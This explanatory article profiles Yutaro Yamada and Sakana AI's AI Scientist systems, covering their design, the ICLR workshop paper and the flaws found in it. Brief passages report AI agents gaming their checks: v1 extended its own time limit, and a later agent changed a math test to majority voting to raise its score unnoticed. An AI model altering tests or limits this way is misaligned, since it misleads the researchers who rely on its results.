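# Yutaro Yamada and The AI Scientist-v2, the system whose AI-written paper passed workshop peer review

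## Yutaro Yamada's research before and at Sakana AI

Yutaro Yamada is a research scientist at Sakana AI, an AI company in Tokyo, and the first-listed author of the April 2025 technical report on The AI Scientist-v2. The system chains calls to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to generate machine learning research ideas, write and run experiments, and write up the results as papers. The team submitted three papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences. Human reviewers scored one above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) call this the first time a fully AI-generated paper passed peer review.

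Sakana AI released the first version of the system, The AI Scientist-v1, in August 2024, and Yamada was not among its authors. He is associated with the 2025 result because he helped lead the work on the second version and wrote the core of its code.

On his homepage in May 2024, Yamada described himself as a PhD student in Statistics and Data Science at Yale University, interested in language models, vision and the robustness of machine learning systems. He listed three research internships: at Facebook in Menlo Park (July 2019 to January 2020), at CyberAgent's AI Lab in Tokyo (summer 2021) and at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle (June 2023 to January 2024). Two Japanese foundations, Funai and Masayoshi Son, gave him scholarships. He finished the doctorate and joined Sakana AI, where he works mainly on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. He is not the surgical robotics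 researcher of the same name, although an online bibliography under that name mixes the two men's papers.

### Stochastic gates

Yamada's best-documented early work addresses an old statistical problem, finding the few inputs ("features") that matter in a large dataset. A medical dataset may hold thousands of measurements per patient, such as the activity of each gene, but only a few hundred patients. Most of the measurements have nothing to do with the disease, and a model that uses all of them will fit chance patterns in the data. The standard tool, LASSO, penalizes the size of the model's weights, which drives many of them to zero. But it works only for linear models, and it shrinks the useful weights too.

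One would rather penalise the number of features directly. The trouble is that neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments in whatever direction reduces the error, and a count jumps from one whole number to the next with no slope to follow. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), which Yamada wrote with Ofir Lindenbaum, Sahand Negahban and Yuval Kluger and which appeared at the ICML conference in 2020, gets round this with random noise. Each input passes through a gate that multiplies it by

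z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

where μ is a number the network learns for that input and ε is fresh noise from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The network minimises its prediction error plus a penalty, λ·ΣΦ(μ/σ). Here Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that a gate is open at all (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution), the sum runs over all inputs, and λ sets how heavily open gates count. So the penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates, and unlike a raw count it changes smoothly with μ.

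Training starts with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. If the noise for one input is 0.2, the gate is 0.7 and the network receives 70% of the input's value. If the noise is −0.7, the sum is −0.2, so the gate is 0 and the network receives nothing from that input on that pass. The chance of a gate being open is initially Φ(1), about 0.84, so with 500 inputs the penalty starts at roughly 421 times λ. The penalty then pushes every μ down, while the prediction error pushes μ up for inputs that help. If a useless input's μ falls to −0.5, the chance of its gate being open drops to Φ(−1), about 0.16. After training, no noise is added, so the gate becomes max(0, −0.5) = 0 and the network no longer uses that input.

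The noise also gives features that the network eliminates early another chance, because it sometimes reopens a closed gate. In a version without noise, those features never come back, because a closed gate passes no signal about whether its feature would have helped.

For the main synthetic tests, Yamada and his co-authors hid 5 informative features among 495 useless ones and generated only 600 samples, 450 of them for training. They ran the test 20 times, in classification and regression versions. Methods based on decision trees ranked the informative features about as well as the gates did, but the gates beat every rival on the F1-score, which rewards both keeping the right features and discarding the wrong ones. On breast cancer survival data, the gated model used 2 of 221 variables and ranked patients' survival times slightly better than a network using all 221, scoring 0.633 against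 0.612 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A random forest came close at 0.626, so the gated model's advantage there was more in using so few variables than in accuracy.

### Spatial understanding in language models

By 2023 Yamada had turned to language models. In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, published in the journal TMLR in 2024, Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model trained only on text can keep track of a layout in space. Their test describes a walk that starts at one corner of a grid. The walker finds, say, a box turtle there, then moves right and finds a table lamp, and continues until the last step leads back to a place already visited. The model has to name the object there, so it must work out that the walker has returned to an earlier place.

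They set such walks on square, triangular and hexagonal grids and on rings. For trees, which have no directions to walk in, they asked about family relations, such as which object is the "cousin" of another. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four open models from Meta's Llama 2 family. For comparison, 18 people answered a sample of the same grid and ring questions. With eight steps per walk, guessing at random among the objects on the path gives an accuracy of 0.125.

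| | Square | Ring | Triangle | Hexagon | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing on all four shapes, and the two smallest Llama models scored at or near zero. GPT-4 did better on trees than on rings, but worse than on squares. In a regression on 6,100 of GPT-4's answers, the type of shape and the number of steps affected accuracy, but the number of edges in the map did not. Yamada and his co-authors suggest that square grids are easier because tables, city blocks and maze puzzles are common in the training text. They could not inspect that text, so this remains a guess, but it fits another of their results. GPT-4 still scored 0.66 when they turned the square grid by 45 degrees.

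GPT-4's mistakes are more interesting than its scores because they are decent evidence that the model represented something of a square grid's two dimensions. In one variant, the prompt lists a three-by-three grid row by row, so an object and the one directly below it are three places apart in the text. If GPT-4 had treated the grid as a plain list, its wrong answers should have become steadily rarer with distance in the text. Instead, they peaked at three and six places away, or one and two rows up or down. On hexagons there was no such pattern, and GPT-4 often just named the first object on the path.

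The GPT-4 version tested dates from March 2023, so the results don't show how well current systems perform. The prompt also told the models to answer without any explanation, which kept them from working through the path step by step, while the people had half an hour for 14 questions. The table therefore compares a model's immediate answer with a person's considered one.

Around the same time, Yamada also published on a "concept association bias" in models that handle both images and text, and worked on language-model agents that design unusual 3D objects. Of his earlier projects, the agent work is closest to his later work at Sakana AI.

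### The AI Scientist-v1

The system he took up there already produced whole papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the first version in *The AI Scientist*. A person supplied a template containing working code for a small, well-known experiment, such as training a little language model on Shakespeare, along with plotting code and a blank paper layout. An LLM then proposed variations on that experiment, scored them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searched a database of published papers to discard ideas that weren't new. A coding assistant called Aider planned a list of experiments and edited the template to run them one after another, up to five in all. If the code crashed or ran too long, Aider received the error message and could try again up to four times. It took notes on each result, then wrote the paper section by section from the notes and plots. Each paper cost less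 than $15, and the system could produce hundreds in a week.

The template was the main constraint. A person had to write new starting code for every new topic, and the ideas stayed close to what that code already did. The experiments also ran in sequence, each modifying the code from the one before. If the first attempt was poorly chosen, the system had no alternatives to return to. The later technical report describes the resulting experiments as short-sighted.

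Sakana AI admitted to other faults in its announcement. The system could not process images, so it produced unreadable plots without detecting the problem. It sometimes implemented its ideas wrongly or compared them unfairly with existing methods, and it had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. In one run, when an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. No outside reviewer had judged the papers for a conference or workshop. The claim that the best papers were good enough for a top conference rested on an automated reviewer that the same team had built.

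### Yamada's part in the second version

The AI Scientist-v2 does not use templates, and it replaces the single line of experiments with a tree search, in which a language model develops many versions of an experiment in branches. According to the contribution statement in the technical report, Yamada wrote the core code for both changes. He also ran the paper-generation experiments, read many of the resulting papers to help choose the submissions, checked the code behind them and wrote detailed analyses of the three that were submitted. Robert Lange and Shengran Hu also took part in the selection and checking, and Lange and Cong Lu also led the writing.

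The order of names is a poor guide to who did what. Yamada, Lange and Cong Lu are equal first authors of the technical report, with Yamada listed first. In March 2026 *Nature* published an article covering both versions of the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It lists four equal first authors "in alphabetical order" by first name: Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Lange and Yamada. A preprint of the same article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), reverses the four names but still describes the order as alphabetical. The contribution descriptions in the *Nature* article are more useful. They credit Chris Lu with the original idea and the first working system, Cong Lu with the original ideas for handing experiments to coding agents, and Yamada again with the tree search and the template-free version. Yamada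 is also one of the article's three corresponding authors, with David Ha of Sakana AI and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia.

These papers have eight authors each, so the opinions in them belong to the group. Yamada also gave a talk on the system at the workshop that had reviewed its papers. The talk's abstract, titled *The AI Scientist-v2*, is more guarded than the papers' introductions. After reporting the accepted paper, Yamada writes that checking the system's output takes a lot of time and that the system struggles to produce "genuinely novel, high-impact hypotheses" or to justify its design choices with real expertise. Yamada also warns of a possible influx of AI-written papers and calls for the research community to agree on rules for disclosing them.

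### Peer review, workshops and conferences

The significance of the workshop result depends on what its reviewers were asked to decide. In peer review, a few researchers in the field read a submitted paper, comment on it and score it. Machine learning venues often use a scale that runs to 10, with 6 meaning a weak accept and 7 an accept. A senior researcher or the organisers then weigh the reviews and make the final decision, the meta-review. Reviewers judge the paper they are given. They do not normally rerun the experiments, and they usually miss mistakes that show only in the code.

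Reviewers also often disagree. In 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The second committee rejected 52% of the papers that the first had accepted, according to the figures Lu and colleagues use as their human benchmark. One favourable set of reviews is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a borderline paper.

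In machine learning, conferences do the job that journals do in most sciences, and a paper in the main programme of ICLR or NeurIPS counts as a full publication. Workshops are smaller, themed meetings attached to a conference, where people present early or exploratory work, often in a few pages. The workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's papers, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), collects negative results and practical failures of deep learning, so a paper reporting that an idea did not work suited its theme. In 2025 the main ICLR conference accepted 32% of its submissions, while ICBINB accepted 70%, a rate high enough to admit a middle-ranked paper.

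## How The AI Scientist-v2 turns a topic into a paper

The AI Scientist-v2 starts from a short description of a research topic. For the three workshop papers, this was the ICBINB theme, taken from the workshop's website. Ordinary code fixes the order of the steps, and language models supply the content of each one. The blogger codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, walks through the released program and finds about a dozen function calls in a row, with no central "scientist" in charge.

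### From a topic to an idea

The system first prompts an LLM to write something like an exciting grant application for research that an academic lab could afford. At each turn the model can either search Semantic Scholar, a database of published papers, or finalise its idea. The system adds any search results to the prompt, and the model revises the proposal over several rounds. The finished idea is a structured record with a title, a hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and the main risks. For the next idea, the system lists the earlier ones in the prompt and instructs the model to propose something different.

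Version 1 based its ideas on the template. In version 2, the model chooses a question before any experiment code exists, and it can look up earlier work while developing the idea. The prompt's wording is only that the model "should" search the literature at least once, though codepointer describes the search as compulsory. Even a model that does search can miss an old idea that goes by another name, because it finds only what it searches for.

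### The four stages

An experiment manager, which is partly an LLM, takes the idea through four stages. A node is one version of the experiment, and the node limits below come from the technical report by Yamada and colleagues.

| Stage | Work | Ends when | Node limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prototype | Get a minimal version working | A basic version runs | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training curves level off and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
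| 3. Main research | Carry out the experiments in the idea | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablations | Remove or change parts to see which ones matter | The budget runs out | 12 |

Each node may run for at most an hour, and a whole paper may take at most 15 hours. The released code runs four nodes in parallel by default, so even if all 57 used their full hour, they would finish in a little over 14 hours. In the third stage, if experiments finish far ahead of the time limit, the system suggests making them more complex.

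More than a third of the nodes go to getting a first version to work, probably because the models of early 2025 often wrote code that crashed. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of six research agents, divided version 2's budget differently, with a tenth for the prototype and half for the main research.

### The tree search

Every stage runs its own tree search. A node holds the plan in words, the experiment script, any error message, the running time, the measured results and an LLM's comments on them. It also holds the plotting script, the figures, a vision-language model's comments on the figures, and a status, "buggy" or "non-buggy". Because each node keeps all of this, the system can go back to any earlier version and branch off from there. The search repeats these steps:

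1. Choose several nodes to expand at once. With a preset probability the system takes a buggy node. Otherwise it takes the non-buggy node that an LLM considers most promising.
2. Give each chosen node a child. An LLM writes a new plan and new Python code, which repair the parent if it was buggy and try to improve on it if it was not.
3. Run the new code. If it crashes, save the error message, mark the child buggy and stop there.
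4. If the code runs, draw figures from the saved results and show them to the vision-language model. If the model reports a fault, such as a missing legend or a misleading plot, mark the child buggy. Otherwise mark it non-buggy.
5. When the stage ends, an LLM compares the candidates and picks one to be the root of the next stage's tree.

The preset probability in the first step was 1.0 in the original settings, with a maximum "debug depth" of 3, according to the supplement to the preprint by Yamada and colleagues. Both terms come from AIDE, an earlier tree search for machine learning code that inspired this one. According to *FML-bench*, the probability in AIDE determines how often the search repairs a randomly chosen failed node at the end of a branch, and the depth limit excludes nodes that have already been through too many repairs. If version 2 uses the terms the same way, the search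 under its original settings always tried repairs first and refined working code only when nothing repairable was left. Later runs used a probability of 0.2 and a maximum depth of 4, so most of the effort went into improving code that already worked.

AIDE ranks its working nodes by a single number, such as accuracy on held-out data. Research seldom has one number to maximise, and two nodes may not be training towards the same objective, so version 2 uses an LLM to compare nodes by their results, the course of their training and the quality of their plots. codepointer notes that, for this reason, the prompt for picking the best node includes a warning against trusting the validation loss (the error on held-out data) too much. The choice therefore depends on the LLM's judgement, which nobody has measured separately.

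The "buggy" label doesn't show whether an experiment tests the right thing, because neither test compares the code with the idea. An experiment that tests the wrong thing still counts as non-buggy if it runs without errors and its plots are clear. An unlabelled axis is enough to make an experiment buggy, even if its results are sound. An LLM also comments on each run, but in the published description its comments don't decide the status.

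Some nodes have special roles. Tuning and ablation nodes each try one change, and the system keeps a list of past attempts to avoid repeating them. At the end of a stage, replication nodes rerun the best experiment with different seeds, three by default. An aggregation node then writes a script that combines the repeats into figures with a mean and a standard deviation, without running an experiment of its own. The repeats guard against a version that did best only by luck, but they don't catch a mistake in the code, which all three share, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

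### A run on shortcut learning

The *Nature* article by Yamada and colleagues shows the tree from one run on shortcut learning, in which a network picks up an easy but unreliable cue. For example, if most of the sevens in a set of training images are red, a network may learn to recognise red and fail on a green seven. The system's idea was that networks learn such cues quickly, so holding back the features they learn fastest might force them to learn more reliable ones.

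The root node built a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which colour was linked to the digit, and tested whether slowing the learning of particular weights made the network more robust. Another node tuned how strongly to slow that learning. One fixed a crash during training and added CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. One balanced the combinations of colour and digit, because some groups would otherwise have been empty, leaving nothing to measure. Further nodes added Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is the misleading cue, and replaced skewed splits of the data with more representative ones. One fixed an error caused by putting images into a table. The ablations then varied the length of the warm-up period, the strength of the penalty and how the penalty adapted during training.

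Much of this is ordinary work for a machine learning student, and the empty groups are a problem that can ruin a comparison unnoticed. People also had some part in it. The system normally downloads data from Hugging Face, a public repository, and its prompt lists ten example datasets. For data from elsewhere, people store the files locally and write instructions for using them. The article's data statement implies that they did this for CelebA and Waterbirds.

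### Writing and checking the figures

After the last stage, a model writes one script that redraws the results of all the stages as the final figures. The model is instructed to load the saved data and not to invent any. The system then searches Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds to find papers to cite, and writes a justification for each paper. Unlike version 1, it drafts the whole paper in one pass and then revises it. The revision prompt includes the current page count and the page limit. For the workshop, the prompts also described what a paper on negative results should look like.

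During revision, the program takes a screenshot of each figure from the finished PDF and gives it to the vision-language model, along with the caption and the sentences that refer to the figure. The model checks that the three agree, that labels and legends are readable and that the appendix doesn't repeat a figure from the main text. This is sensible because a paper can compile without errors and still have a caption that doesn't match its figure. The *Nature* article still lists duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, despite the checks and searches meant to prevent them.

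### Which models did the work

For the workshop papers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the experiment code, OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on results and figures, and the writing stage used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. The main configuration in the *Nature* article is newer. OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticises code, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and GPT-4o still reviews the figures and ranks the working nodes. The later runs also had 16 to 20 nodes per stage. The article's measurements of newer models are therefore weak evidence about the system that wrote the accepted paper.

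### What the Automated Reviewer's scores can show

Those measurements depend on the Automated Reviewer, which the team built to score papers in bulk. OpenAI's o4-mini reads a paper and fills in a review form based on the NeurIPS guidelines, including an overall score from 1 to 10. It does this five times, and a further call writes the meta-review. Yamada and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with real ICLR decisions. They separated papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, from 2025 papers, which it could not have seen. The figures for human reviewers come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

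| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Rejecting everything, 2017–2024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on papers the conference accepted and one on papers it rejected. The Automated Reviewer matches people on this measure, and Sakana AI concludes that it is as reliable as they are. But they tend to make different mistakes. The human committees rejected about half of the good papers and accepted about one in six of the bad ones. The Automated Reviewer accepted most of the good papers, but also nearly half of the bad ones, or slightly more than half in 2025. On the older papers, it was right no more often than a reviewer who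 rejected everything would have been.

Accepting weak papers is the worse error when judging AI-written papers, since most of them are presumably weak. If 10 out of 100 deserve acceptance and the error rates for 2017–2024 carry over, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 and about 40 of the other 90. The human committees would accept about 5 of the 10 and about 15 of the 90. Whether the rates carry over is unknown, because the test used ordinary conference submissions. The article also acknowledges that the comparison sets ICLR papers against NeurIPS papers.

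An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good. Its scores are better for comparing batches of papers, and the article makes two such comparisons. In the first, the team ran the system with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law", which is a strong term for a trend over release dates. Each point on the graph averages only three or six papers, and the graph combines runs with and without templates, so changes in the system may account for part of the rise.

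The second comparison varied the number of search nodes (4, 8, 16 and 32), with 30 papers for each setting. Larger searches scored better, but the averages all fell roughly between 3.2 and 4 out of 10, well short of the 6 that counts as a weak accept. Both comparisons relied on CelebA and Waterbirds for the template-free runs, which suggests a narrow range of topics.

The Automated Reviewer is also limited because it reads the paper but never sees the code, and calibrating it against conference decisions cannot fix this. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found four recurrent faults in AI scientist systems: badly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused metrics, and running many experiments but reporting the most flattering. A well-written paper can hide all four. If newer models write more convincingly, their papers will score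 higher even if the experiments are no better.

### Whether the templates are gone

According to the technical report, version 2 "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". When Sakana AI released the code in April 2025, the blogger lovkush checked this claim in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* and found a problem in the first prompt, which calls for proposals that can start "from the provided codebase". The program for generating ideas did insert human-written code at that point, and its default experiment name was still "nanoGPT", the name of a version 1 template.

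lovkush concluded that the claim was literally false but that the change was real. Unlike version 1's templates, the files that came with version 2 only loaded data and trained a neural network, so they could serve as a starting point for a wide range of questions. lovkush also admitted to having skimmed the report and possibly missed something. codepointer's later walk-through describes a file for generating ideas whose name marks it as template-free, although the launch script still passes along a path to a code file, so starting code seems to remain an option.

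With The AI Scientist-v2, nobody has to write a new experiment for each new topic. Sakana AI describes the trade-off in the notes to its code. According to the passage lovkush quotes, version 2 "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1", especially where a strong template exists, and it succeeds less often. lovkush points out that neither the technical report nor the original announcement included this warning. The warning matters for interpreting the workshop result because a system with a low success rate depends more on people to pick out its good papers.

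### The Agentic Scientist

Yamada's next system partly returns to human guidance. He is one of three equal first authors on the paper by Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*. The paper describes his part as work done "while he was at Sakana AI", which implies he has since left the company.

Lange and colleagues criticise fully autonomous agents, including their own earlier systems, for exploring too narrow a range of ideas and improving their scores only in small steps. Such agents can end up doing little more than elaborate tuning of settings. The earlier systems also checked only loosely whether the code implemented the idea, which let weak experiments through.

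The new system therefore begins with a specification that contains a working program and a way of scoring changes to it. People can write the specification or have an agent draft it, though drafting is still unreliable for larger tasks. A controller then runs several workers in parallel. In each cycle, one agent reads the record of past attempts and commits to a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which lists the conditions the work must meet. This agent isn't allowed to run experiments. A second agent writes the code and tests it against the rubric. Later agents add baselines and ablations, write the paper with a map from each claim to its source, and compare the paper's numbers with the data. With the rubric, the system checks whether the code does what the idea requires, which version 2's "non-buggy" label did not show. However, a correct program with a higher score can become a worker's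 new best even if it fails part of the rubric.

The ablations provide only modest evidence for this design. One task was to improve a program that trains a language model to solve math problems. On it, two workers matched the best result of one in less than half the time, but four brought no further gain. Sharing what they had learned sped up the workers' search, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant over three runs. In a separate comparison, the choice of underlying model mattered more than the coding software around it. The main ablations did not include a version without rubrics, so they can't show how much the rubrics contribute.

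In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the test in a way the rubric did not cover. The original test allowed the model a single attempt, but the agent had it take a majority vote over several answers, which raised the score without improving the training. The rubric left this out because the instructions had never said that the test must stay fixed. The scoring program did not detect the change either, and the researchers found it by reading the programs.

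The system's best outside result came from a project that Yamada led, with a great deal of human steering. The project studied "error diffusion", a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard approach. People chose the subject, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, moved the method to a new kind of task partway through, and checked the code, results and references. They also toned down the text, changing a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" a rival to say that it performs "on par". Before submission, they added words equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. Reviewers for ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, returned a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk.

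People set up the tasks, but the system produced some useful results without steering during the run. In one case, it received a paper and code for a method that turns documents into small add-on weights for a language model, and had to retrieve one of up to four facts hidden in a long text. In the best run, it found that the choice of weights should depend on the question. Accuracy reached 98.0% with this step, compared with at most 51.7% for the alternatives without it. In another case, the system designed an optimiser that equalled or beat a standard one, CMA-ES, on five of seven unfamiliar robot control tasks. On the mathematics task, its best program raised test accuracy from 47.8% to 68.0%, mostly by combining already published techniques.

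None of the autonomous papers went to outside reviewers, so there is no direct comparison with the steered one. The Automated Reviewer scored 70 of them, from five tasks. Papers with better experimental results tended to score higher than others on the same task. The overall correlation was 0.44, but one task showed almost no relationship.

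## The ICLR workshop experiment and the flaws in the accepted paper

### How people chose the three papers

For the ICBINB workshop, The AI Scientist-v2 first generated about twenty ideas, all on core machine learning topics. The team wanted more applied work, so it changed the prompt to ask for uses of deep learning in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and the system generated about twenty more. People picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second. The system then ran each idea several times with different seeds, and people picked the best paper from each set of runs. Yamada and colleagues don't give the number of seeds in their technical report, so outsiders can't work out how many finished papers the team discarded.

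According to the *Nature* article by Lu, Lu and colleagues, the team looked for ideas that suited the workshop, code that ran and implemented the idea correctly, and proper formatting. They submitted papers only to ICBINB, so the reported success was not picked from attempts at several workshops.

Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of the submitted papers, but people prepared the data for one of them, a paper on detecting crop pests. The system struggled to fetch real-world datasets, so the team downloaded one from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments. Yamada and colleagues mention this in an appendix, while their main text describes everything after the choice of topic as free of human intervention. The accepted paper is unaffected because its code generated its own data.

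Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), said that people "merely" supplied the broad topic and picked three papers to submit. It left out the changed prompt and the choice of ideas.

### Consent, warning and withdrawal

The reviewers were human subjects, so the team obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board. ICLR's leadership and the workshop organisers also gave permission. After talking to the organisers, the team submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. It agreed in advance to withdraw all three after review, whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers belong in the scientific record.

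The technical report is inconsistent about what reviewers knew beforehand. Yamada and colleagues write twice that reviewers learned in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated and could decline to review them, but once that reviewers learned of the experiment "only after peer review". The ethics statement in the *Nature* article supports the first version but gives no dates. ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) confirm this version, as they told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and gave them until 11 February to opt out, with reviews due on 28 February. The guidelines did not name Sakana AI, so the conflicting sentence may mean that reviewers learned the details only afterwards.

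The warning may have lowered the scores by making reviewers more suspicious, or raised them if those most hostile to AI-written papers opted out.

### The scores and the wording of the claim

Three reviewers gave the paper on compositional generalization 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. That placed it around 19th of 43 submissions, roughly the top 45%. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

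The organisers knew that the team would withdraw the paper, so they did not carry out a meta-review, and the paper was never formally accepted. The three main accounts treat this point differently.

| | Claim | Called a first? | On the missing decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, March 2025 | Passed "the same peer-review process that human scientists go through" | Yes, "to our knowledge" | The organisers could in theory have rejected it |
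| Technical report, April 2025 | A "peer-review-accepted workshop paper" | Yes | It "would have been accepted" had a person written it |
| *Nature* article, March 2026 | Passed "the first round of peer review" for a workshop | No | The organisers said acceptance was very likely |

The *Nature* abstract is the most carefully worded of the three and gives the workshop's 70% acceptance rate immediately after the claim. The announcement's text openly discloses the missing meta-review, but its title calls the paper a "publication", although it was never published. A workshop with such a high acceptance rate would probably not have rejected the paper.

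### Whether it was the first

The start-up Autoscience had already announced a similar result. On 3 March 2025, AI News (2025) reported that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted papers by the company's system, Carl. Buntz (2025) reported that three of Carl's four workshop submissions were accepted, and that Autoscience called Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. R&D World (2025) learned of this only after covering Sakana AI's result, and added an editor's note to its article.

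Sakana AI's case depends on the words "fully AI-generated". In a footnote to its announcement, it discusses an unnamed group in the Tiny Papers track, evidently Autoscience. It quotes the group as saying that people had to write the related-work section, polish the language and fix citations and formatting. Sakana AI adds that the reviewers of those papers recommended rejection on average, and that the track accepted them because it aims to be inclusive. Sakana AI is a competitor, but its account draws on the group's own report, and Undark (2026) also describes Carl's papers as having "varying levels of human input".

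Intology, another start-up, also reported ICLR workshop acceptances for its system Zochi in March 2025. Yamada and colleagues group Zochi with Carl as systems that involved some human oversight, but they do not describe what people did in Zochi's case.

Carl's acceptance therefore came earlier and was an actual acceptance. Sakana AI has a good claim to the first paper without human editing to score high enough for acceptance.

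### What the accepted paper tested

The paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*, is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can work out 3+4 and 7×2 can also work out 3×7, but neural networks often fail at this. The system proposed adding a penalty during training, meant to make the network represent expressions in terms of their parts.

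The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It turns each symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses that to update a running memory, called the hidden state. The paper defines the penalty as

L = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²,

where T is the number of symbols, hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring symbols. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times L. Suppose the states for the three symbols in "3+4" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The squared changes are 2 and 1, so L is 1.5, and with the paper's usual λ of 0.1 the penalty adds 0.15 to the error. The hope was that smaller changes from one symbol to the next would lead to additive representations, a simple kind of compositionality.

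The original idea included machine translation and two standard tests of compositional generalization, SCAN and COGS. The finished paper used only arithmetic, with 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right, counting any output within 0.5 of the answer as correct. A larger λ reduced L, as intended, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. The paper also reported that accuracy dropped as "operator complexity" increased, with or without the penalty, and concluded that regularization of this kind may not be enough.

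### What the team found in the code

The most serious fault is that the test data overlapped with the training data, although the accepted paper described the test expressions as "not seen during training". Yamada and colleagues reproduce an example of the code that generated the expressions. It picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and puts an operator between them, so each operator allows only 81 expressions. When they generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set on average.

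The overlap was probably much higher than 57%. Two operators allow only 162 different expressions. After 1,000 random draws, the chance that a particular expression is still missing from the training set is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test question would also have appeared in it. The published figure is consistent with counting each distinct expression only once, since 200 draws contain on average about 115 different expressions, which is roughly 57% of 200.

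A test of compositional generalization has to keep some combinations out of the training data, for example by training on sums and products but leaving out every product that involves a 3. In this experiment, hardly any of the test combinations were new, so the network could do well by remembering answers. The paper's negative result may be true, but the experiment can't show whether the penalty helps with new combinations.

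The finding about operator complexity has a related problem. In the published code, every expression has only one operator, so greater "complexity" can only mean that more kinds of operator were available. The paper also mentions nested expressions, but the team noted in its comments that the data had none.

The paper also misdescribed its method. It defined the penalty on hidden states, but the code applied it to the embeddings. A symbol's embedding is the same wherever the symbol appears, and every digit in these expressions sits next to an operator, so the penalty pulls the embeddings of digits and operators towards each other. This makes the symbols harder to tell apart without directly constraining how the network combines them.

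Several of the paper's descriptions contradict its figures. An appendix compares the LSTM with a version with an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input. The text describes their accuracy as similar, but the figure shows 100% for the attention version, far above the plain LSTM. When the team reran both, the plain LSTM scored 85% and the attention version 100%. With numbers from 10 to 19, they scored 0% and 56%. The paper attributed the supposed lack of improvement to deeper limits in the architecture, although its own data showed that changing the architecture helped a great deal. It also denied that larger embeddings consistently improved accuracy, although the figure showed accuracy rising and then levelling off.

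The paper also has citation errors. It cites a 2016 textbook for the LSTM instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it, and one reference lists an author called "Mentor".

The team gave the paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop submission and 4 as a conference submission, both lower than any score from the workshop's reviewers. They still called it "technically sound", which is generous because the paper's generalization test repeated questions from training.

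### What the reviewers caught

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews, and the technical report summarises all three. The table compares the reviews with the paper's main faults.

| Fault | Where it appeared | Did reviewers raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little reason to expect the penalty to help | Main text | Yes |
| Only synthetic arithmetic | Main text | Yes |
| LSTM credited to a textbook | Main text | No |
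| Attention result misread | Appendix | No |
| Penalty applied to embeddings | Code | No |
| Test questions repeated from training | Code | No |

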